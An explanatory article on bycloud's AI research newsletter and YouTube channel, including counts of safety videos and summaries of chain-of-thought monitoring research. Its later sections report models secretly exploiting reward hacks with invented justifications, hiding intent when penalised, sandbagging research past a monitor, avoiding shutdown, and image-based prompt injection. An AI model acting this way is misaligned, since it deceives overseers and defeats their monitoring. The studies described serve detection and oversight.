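# The AI Timeline: bycloud's weekly newsletter on AI research papers

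## What is The AI Timeline, and how does it relate to bycloud's YouTube channel?

The AI Timeline is a weekly newsletter on research in artificial intelligence (AI). Its maker, who works under the name bycloud, also runs a YouTube channel about AI papers, new models and industry news. Each issue of the newsletter briefly summarises several recent papers, while a video normally spends five to twenty minutes on one subject. In 2023 bycloud also used the name The AI Timeline for eleven news videos (the video series), mostly about products and companies.

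### Preprints and the demand for a weekly selection

Many of the papers a newsletter like this covers are preprints, which are made public before other researchers have reviewed them. Traditionally, a researcher submits a paper to a journal or conference, a few specialists read it, and an editor or committee accepts or rejects it some months later. Many AI researchers don't wait for that and upload their papers to arXiv, an open online archive, where they usually appear within days. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and scholarly in form, but they don't judge whether its results are right. The paper may pass review at a conference later, or never be reviewed at all.

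The gain in speed leaves readers with a sorting problem. Find My Papers AI, a search tool that bycloud built, covers over 300,000 AI papers posted to arXiv from 2019 to 2025, according to its about page, *Find Any AI Research Semantically*. That averages more than 800 papers a week, and the later weeks must have brought more because the field grew over the period. No one can read that many papers, and few people could even skim the abstracts.

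Weekly selections deal with this by leaving out nearly all papers. *AI Papers of the Week*, which the organisation DAIR.AI has run since April 2023, lists 520 papers for 2025. That is ten a week, or a little over one in a hundred if the weekly total is roughly 800. The entries are short. One covers *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper on how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The entry describes the framework in one sentence and its three kinds of evaluation and new metric in another, but a reader has to open the paper to find out how the metric works.

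Other people who explain papers on YouTube have also started newsletters. Louis Bouchard wanted to follow new research but didn't have time to read every interesting paper, so he began making a video and an article each week about the one that interested him most. More than a year later, he started a newsletter to collect these pieces in one place, so it carries the same explanations as his videos. An issue of The AI Timeline instead covers several papers, while bycloud's videos mostly treat one subject each.

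### The YouTube channel

The channel predates the chatbot boom. A list of bycloud's videos, dated 17 May 2025, goes back to 2020, when a typical video ran for three to six minutes and demonstrated a single tool, such as a program that restored old photographs or one that turned faces into cartoons. Much of the channel covered image generators in 2022, and language models followed in 2023. By 2024, bycloud was devoting whole videos to proposed neural network designs, including Mamba, which is meant to process long texts with less computation than the transformer, the design behind most language models.

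The channel uses internet humour. A 2022 video on the history of AI is titled "history of the entire AI field, i guess", after a well-known comic video on the history of the world, and a clip about Mamba is titled "Mamba Architecture Lobotomy Kaisen", after a meme about a Japanese comic. The subjects can be quite technical.

Between the end of the video series in summer 2023 and mid-May 2025, bycloud added 94 videos to the channel. Six are clips of a minute or less, and four are recordings of live streams. The other 84, nearly all five to twenty minutes long, average a little under one a week, and a fair number of them review a new model or follow a controversy instead of explaining a paper. At that pace, the channel can explain at most a few dozen papers a year, fewer than DAIR.AI's selection covers in two months.

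A video can go much further into its one subject. "Attention Sink: The Fluke That Made LLMs Actually Usable" runs for nine and a quarter minutes. It heads the list of 17 May 2025 and is missing from a list of bycloud's videos stored on 14 May, so bycloud probably released it in the days between. Its subject takes some explaining:

- A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it spreads a set of weights, its attention, over that token and the ones before it, and the weights have to add up to one.
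- Sometimes nothing earlier in the text is relevant. The weight still has to go somewhere, and trained models tend to put it on the very first token, whatever that token happens to mean. This is the attention sink.
- A chatbot that drops the oldest text to save memory drops the first token too, and its output can then collapse into nonsense. Keeping a handful of the opening tokens prevents the collapse.

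Someone new to the idea of attention needs all three steps, and a brief summary has room for perhaps one. A video can also come out long after the research it covers, whereas a weekly issue covers recent papers. Researchers named the attention sink in 2023, well over a year before bycloud's video.

The channel has occasionally tried the newsletter's kind of coverage. "The 10 Most Cited AI Research Papers of 2024" covers ten papers in just under twelve minutes, or about seventy seconds each, which is closer to a written digest read aloud than to bycloud's usual explanations. However, its papers were chosen by citation count, which takes months to build up and can't help choose among papers a few days old.

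### The video series of 2023

The eleven videos called The AI Timeline are numbered, and the events in their titles date them fairly closely. The first, "Google's Back In The AI Race", fits Google's developer conference of 10 May 2023. The fourth is about Apple's headset, announced on 5 June. The tenth mentions Llama 2, Meta's language model, released on 18 July, and the eleventh mentions version 1.0 of SDXL, Stability AI's image generator, released on 26 July. The eleven episodes came out over about eleven weeks, so the series was weekly, as the newsletter is now.

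The first six episodes of the video series run four to eight minutes each, and most have a single headline as their title. From the seventh on, episodes run from thirteen to nearly twenty minutes, and their titles list several items and end in "& More". The whole series runs just over two hours, including 84 minutes from the last five episodes.

The series covered research papers as one part of the week's talk about AI. The eighth episode leads with a language model meant to take in a billion tokens at once, and the tenth includes HyperDreamBooth, a method from Google researchers for generating new pictures of a person from one photograph. The series also covered Code Interpreter, a feature that let ChatGPT write and run code; an AI-generated episode of *South Park*; Sam Altman's cryptocurrency venture; and a proposed cage fight between technology executives.

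No twelfth episode appeared in the following 21 months. The workload may have been the reason, though this is a guess. Besides a quarter of an hour of edited news every week, bycloud was making separate videos on subjects such as Meta's music generator and a proposed standard for labelling AI images. Bycloud then covered news in single-topic videos, including a seven-minute one on the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and later ones on model releases such as Claude 3 and Llama 3.

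### The newsletter and the channel since then

The newsletter shares its name and weekly schedule with the video series, and both cover several items per edition. The newsletter is written, however, and focuses on research papers, so it mostly leaves out product launches and boardroom news, the staples of the video series. It may be a successor with a narrower subject, but these similarities are the only evidence for that, and a creator may reuse a good name without meaning to continue the earlier series.

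The video catalogue gives only titles and running times, so it doesn't show when or on which platform the newsletter first appeared, how many issues and readers it has had, what is free and what is paid, whether bycloud calls it a continuation of the video series, or which papers went from an issue into a video. None of the video titles up to May 2025 mentions the newsletter, but bycloud may still have advertised it on the channel, because YouTubers usually put such links in the description or mention them while speaking. Bycloud does use the channel to present other projects, such as the chatbot in the spring 2025 video "I built a chatbot that can answer all the new AI concepts".

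The channel continued after the spring of 2025. As of June 2026, the *bycloud* entry in a third-party wiki describes two research explainers that are absent from the May 2025 lists. One is about Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a deep network, each layer adds its result to a running total, and as the total grows, any single layer's contribution counts for less. Attention Residuals is meant to counter this dilution. The other video is about evolution strategies, a training method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them, and shifts the model towards the alterations that did well. Researchers had long thought the method unsuitable for large neural networks, and the video is about its return as a way to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

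## What does a weekly issue contain, and how are its papers chosen?

Neither the video catalogue nor the web pages about bycloud's search tool describe an issue of the newsletter. Without the issues themselves, it is unknown how many papers one normally covers, how long the summaries are, whether they come with industry news, figures, links or sponsorship, and how the format has changed since the early issues. It is also unknown how closely a summary follows its paper, whether it includes the paper's limitations, and what criteria bycloud uses to choose papers.

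### Choosing among new papers

New papers don't have citation counts to go by yet, so anyone choosing among them has to rely on the paper itself, the reputation of the people or laboratory behind it, and the attention it has received on social media. Papers from well-known laboratories tend to get attention regardless of quality, and a good paper from an unknown group may get none in its first week. Two newsletters that rely on different signals could therefore choose almost entirely different papers in the same week.

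The videos give some idea of bycloud's own interests. Of the twenty released in the months up to *Anthropic Just Proved Reasoning AIs Would Silently Cheat*, in spring 2025, sixteen have one of six leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Google and xAI) or one of their models in the title. But about half of the sixteen review new models and products or deal with a controversy, and a newsletter about papers would have less reason to cover those subjects.

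New network designs are another recurring subject, with ten titles from early 2024 to spring 2025. Three of these are about Mamba. One is about xLSTM, which revives an older design for processing text, and another is about the Kolmogorov-Arnold Network, which changes the basic unit that neural networks are built from. Open models, which anyone can download and run, also come up often. Bycloud covered several versions of Meta's Llama, made a guide to running language models at home, and released three videos about DeepSeek in early 2025. The channel also reviewed closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

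These patterns may not carry over to the newsletter. A video has to attract viewers with a single subject, which favours famous names and dramatic results. A newsletter issue covers several papers and goes to people who have already subscribed, so bycloud can include an obscure paper with little risk. Although the catalogue is a reasonable guide to bycloud's interests, it is therefore weak evidence of what gets into an issue.

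DAIR.AI publishes more about the format of its weekly list, but not much more about its criteria. It describes the papers in *AI Papers of the Week* as "hand-picked" and counted 1,760 of them in 176 issues by August 2026, which is exactly ten an issue. A fixed number means that the eleventh paper of a busy week is left out even if it is better than the tenth paper of a quiet week. Each paper on the site's overview has a topic label, but some of the labels are odd, so a reader who browses by label would miss some relevant papers. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used a language model to search for new mathematical results, is labeled "Safety", and a study of ways to attack GPT-4 through its newer features is labeled "Training".

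### Find My Papers AI

Bycloud's search tool, Find My Papers AI, is a semantic search engine, which means it looks for papers close in meaning to a question, even when they use different words. A user asks about a subject and gets an answer with references, on average in under two minutes. According to the tool's about page, the database is about one terabyte, or a little over three megabytes per paper. The tool most likely stores whole papers, since that is a plausible size for a paper with its figures, and the abstracts alone would probably fit into a single gigabyte.

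The about page emphasizes preventing hallucinations most. These are false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. According to the page, the system checks its references at every step and cites only papers that exist, so an error could arise only at the last stage, when the system writes the answer. This addresses a well-known problem, since chatbots have often invented papers with convincing titles and authors. But the system could still misdescribe a real paper when it writes the answer. The page calls that stage "rigorously tested" but gives no error rate. A feature for locating the relevant section of a paper was still "coming soon", so users might have had to search the whole paper to check an answer.

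The tool dates from about the spring of 2025. Future Tools' *Find My Papers* (2025) has listed it since May 2025, and bycloud's chatbot video from that spring probably presents it, though the video's title doesn't name it. SourceForge's *Find My Papers AI* lists a free version, paid plans from nine dollars a month and API access, but shows no user reviews. The latest sign of activity is WhichAITools' *Find My Papers* (2026), dated 29 January, which describes a credit system with three breadths of search (standard, wide and extreme-wide). That directory entry is weak evidence that the tool worked, and it doesn't show whether the tool was still running later in 2026.

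Neither the tool's about page nor the directories mention bycloud using it to pick papers for the newsletter. It also isn't an obvious fit for that job, because a search engine needs a question, while the editor of a weekly selection has to notice new work that nobody has thought to ask about yet. The about page says that the database grows daily but also that it stops at 2025. If that limit still holds, the tool can't find the papers that a 2026 issue would cover, though it could still help with background, such as finding earlier papers that tried a similar method.

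## How much of the coverage is safety and interpretability research?

The share of The AI Timeline that covers safety or interpretability research is unknown, because measuring it would require counting papers across many issues. For the same reason, it is unknown whether the newsletter covered particular safety papers, such as *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which AI researchers discussed widely in July 2025.

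The YouTube channel is easier to measure than the newsletter. Of the 83 full-length videos bycloud released between the end of the video series and 14 May 2025, six (about 7%) have titles about safety or interpretability. The newsletter's share may be quite different.

### Counting the videos

Each video is categorised by the main aim of the work in its title. Safety research is work to find, measure or prevent harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems, and interpretability research is work to explain what happens inside a model. Capabilities research is work to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper. "Other" covers product reviews, industry news, guides and general surveys. The count leaves out live streams and clips of a minute or less. It stops at 14 May 2025, so it doesn't include the attention sink video.

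| Category | Videos | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 34 | Mamba, DeepSeek-R1, training across distant computers |
| Safety research | 4 | Reasoning models that "silently cheat", attacks through images |
| Interpretability | 2 | Anthropic's work on the features inside language models |
| Other | 43 | Reviews of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, AI video generators, Altman's dismissal |

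The line between capabilities research and "other" is loose, since a "deep dive" into a new Llama model partly reviews it and partly explains how Meta built it. Without the "other" videos, six of 40 (15%) cover safety or interpretability, which is probably the fairer comparison for a newsletter about papers. Those six videos run for 53 minutes out of nearly fifteen hours, or about 6%.

Four more videos could arguably join the six:

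- "5 New AI Scams You Should Tell Your Parents About" is about harm from AI, but it looks like consumer advice, so it counts as "other".
- "Cheating LLM Benchmarks Is Easier Than You Think…" is about misleading test scores. Unreliable tests are a problem for safety too, but these benchmarks mostly measure ability. It also counts as "other".
- A video on the Platonic representation hypothesis covers the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. This concerns the inside of models, but it is a broad claim about learning and doesn't explain how a particular model reaches an answer. It counts as "other" as well.
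- "Why 'Grokking' AI Would Be A Key To AGI" is about models that suddenly learn a general rule long after they have memorised their training examples. Interpretability researchers have studied the effect closely, but the title presents it as a route to more capable AI, so it counts as capabilities research.

Including all four would bring the total to ten of 83, or 12%. "Why AI Simulated DOOM Is Actually Absurd" is about a neural network that Google researchers trained to simulate *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game, so it doesn't belong among the ten, despite its title.

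The two later videos in the third-party wiki, on Attention Residuals and evolution strategies, are about capabilities research. Two videos are too few to show whether the mix changed after May 2025.

### The six videos

The two interpretability videos follow one line of research at Anthropic. "Reading AI's Mind", from autumn 2023, explains mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one doesn't reveal much. That October, Anthropic's researchers published a method that addressed this in a very small language model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the small model's internal activity from a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. They extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and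 many of the features had a recognisable meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

"I Am The Golden Gate Bridge & Why That's Important." covers the follow-up, in which Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use. In May 2024 they reported finding millions of features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When they held that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour and wasn't merely correlated with it. The work matters to safety because the researchers also found features connected with deception, flattery and dangerous content.

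"Forcefully controlling AI's ideology doesn't really work... (yet?)" is harder to classify. The video came out in late 2024, soon after Anthropic's researchers had tried to change a model's social and political biases by turning features up or down. They could shift the bias they targeted, but often shifted others too. If the video is about that study, it could count as interpretability instead of safety, but the total would still be six.

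"Hacking AI With Images" describes an attack on models that accept pictures. An attacker writes instructions into an image, sometimes in a colour people can barely see, and the model may follow them as though the user had typed them. This is security research, but it belongs under safety here because the attack makes a system do something its user didn't ask for.

The remaining two, both from spring 2025, are "Anthropic found a 'terrifying' consequence of adding reasoning to AI" and "Anthropic Just Proved Reasoning AIs Would Silently Cheat". So at least four of the six videos are about Anthropic's work. A viewer who relied on the channel for safety research would have heard much less about work from universities, government institutes and other companies.

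### The "silently cheat" video and Anthropic's experiment

"Silently cheat" most likely refers to *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic's researchers. The dates fit, since the paper reached arXiv in early May and the video was the newest on the channel on 14 May. But Anthropic had already published the paper on its website on 3 April, close to the release of the "terrifying" video, whose title would also suit the paper. Bycloud may have covered the same research twice, in which case the six videos cover only five pieces of research.

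The paper asks whether a model's chain of thought reveals what actually led to its answer. This matters because developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading that text. The researchers couldn't observe the model's "true" reasoning directly, so they created situations in which they knew one of its causes:

1. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer, say B.
2. They asked the same question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
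3. If the model now answered C, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers corrected their results for answers that would have switched by chance.
4. They checked whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

Some of the six kinds of hint were fairly innocent, such as the professor's opinion or a visual pattern that marked the right answers in earlier examples. Others would worry a developer more, such as an answer visible in the test's grading code or one described as obtained through unauthorised access.

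When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

The researchers then tested whether more training would make the reasoning more honest. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to difficult problems. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

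The last experiment, which deals most directly with cheating, used six training environments that rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The models learned to use the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. TechSpot reported that the models instead made up justifications for the wrong answers.

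Bycloud's title describes this last experiment reasonably well, but "proved" and "would" are stronger than the evidence. The researchers planted the hints and rewarded the models for using them. The experiment showed that models can learn to exploit a flaw without mentioning it, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. A model that doesn't mention the flaw also isn't necessarily trying to deceive, since it may have written a plausible argument for an answer it had already settled on.

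The researchers drew a narrower conclusion. They thought that reading the chain of thought was a promising way to notice bad behaviour, but that a clean-looking chain of thought couldn't rule it out. They also noted that their questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so the models could leave out the hint and still answer. Ten minutes is enough time to explain this, but it isn't clear from the title whether bycloud did, and many people see a video's title without watching the video.

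### Later work on reading the chain of thought

The July 2025 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly selection of safety papers, includes research that found monitoring still effective on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. A harmful plan is harder to hide when the model has to write out intermediate steps to carry it out. The hint experiment used easy questions, so it is weak evidence about long, difficult tasks, which are also where a capable model could do the most damage.

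The same edition covers a possible remedy, verbalization fine-tuning. Researchers train a model to admit when something in the prompt has influenced its answer, then put it through reinforcement learning that rewards exploiting such cues. Undetected reward hacking fell from 88% to 6%. The method mainly makes the cheating visible, and the developer still has to stop it by fixing the reward or discarding the model.

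The obvious alternative, penalising a model whenever its chain of thought reveals bad intentions, can make matters worse. In a study covered in the March 2025 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this kind of training led to obfuscation. The model can learn to avoid the incriminating words while keeping the behaviour, so the developer loses the warning sign.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, turned the question into a broader set of measurements. Its researchers used three kinds of test:

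- Some change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning what effect the change had, much as in Anthropic's hint experiment.
- Some check whether a monitor can tell which method the model used to reach its answer.
- Others check whether a monitor can detect a property of the result, such as a hidden flaw in the model's work.

The paper's metric, g-mean², is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

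OpenAI's researchers found most of the leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning generally helped. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't make monitoring much harder. These findings are more encouraging than the title of bycloud's May 2025 video suggests, and someone who saw only the video would have missed them. They may not hold for later models, because developers keep changing how they train them.

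### Which prominent papers are missing?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* would be a good test of a newsletter's safety coverage. Researchers from several leading AI companies wrote it with academics and independent safety researchers, and argued that readable reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to oversee models. The paper was prominent enough to reach newsletters that don't specialise in safety. The Sequence, another AI newsletter, for example, devoted an editorial to it and called it a must-read.

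One concern in the paper was that future models might reason in internal numbers instead of words. In early 2025, bycloud covered such a design in the video "Meta's Reasoning AI Model... Reasons Without Using Words?" The count above includes it under capabilities research because these designs mainly aim for better or more efficient reasoning. But if they replaced written reasoning, overseers would have nothing to read. Counting by main aim misses safety implications like this one, which a good summary of a capabilities paper could mention in a sentence.

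A rougher test is possible for the videos. The March 2025 highlights of *AI Safety at the Frontier* include five subjects besides the obfuscation study:

- methods for finding a hidden objective that researchers have trained into a model
- circuit tracing, which maps the steps between a model's input and its output
- experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberately did poor machine learning research without a simple monitor noticing
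- evidence that models' chains of thought often misrepresent their reasoning
- Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence

Only the fourth entry clearly matches one of bycloud's video titles from that spring, although the "terrifying" video could be about one of the others. The channel releases less than one video a week and also covers new models, so the missing matches aren't much of a criticism. A weekly newsletter would have had room for dozens of papers over the same period, so an omission from it would be more informative.

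### Comparison with Import AI

Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, combines research papers with policy and Clark's own commentary. *Import AI 414*, from spring 2025, has three headline subjects: a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at persuading others to choose both right and wrong answers, OpenAI models that avoided being shut down, and weather prediction. By the rule used for the videos, the first two are safety research and the third is capabilities research.

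The result is different for Clark's *Import AI 473*, from 2026, where at most one of the three headlines could count as safety or interpretability research. The issue starts with a policy paper from the research organisation RAND on American strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people. RAND recommends spending money now to keep several options open, because no one knows how the technology will develop. Another headline is about human brain tissue in a mouse's skull, which is neuroscience. The only possible candidate is the headline about "machine hermeneutics" (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation).

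DAIR.AI's lists vary in a similar way. *The week of Dec 22* (2025) begins with *Monitoring Monitorability*, while *The week of Jul 7* (2025) begins with two capabilities papers. One introduces Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them at a time, and the other describes a network that learns how to divide text into pieces. A fair estimate for any of these newsletters, including bycloud's, would need issues from many weeks.

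Clark often discusses the risks of AI in Import AI, so readers can consider those views when judging the selection. Bycloud's view of AI risk is unknown and can't be inferred from the videos, because someone could enjoy explaining the Golden Gate Bridge experiment while thinking the dangers are exaggerated, or spend most of the year on new network designs despite being very worried.
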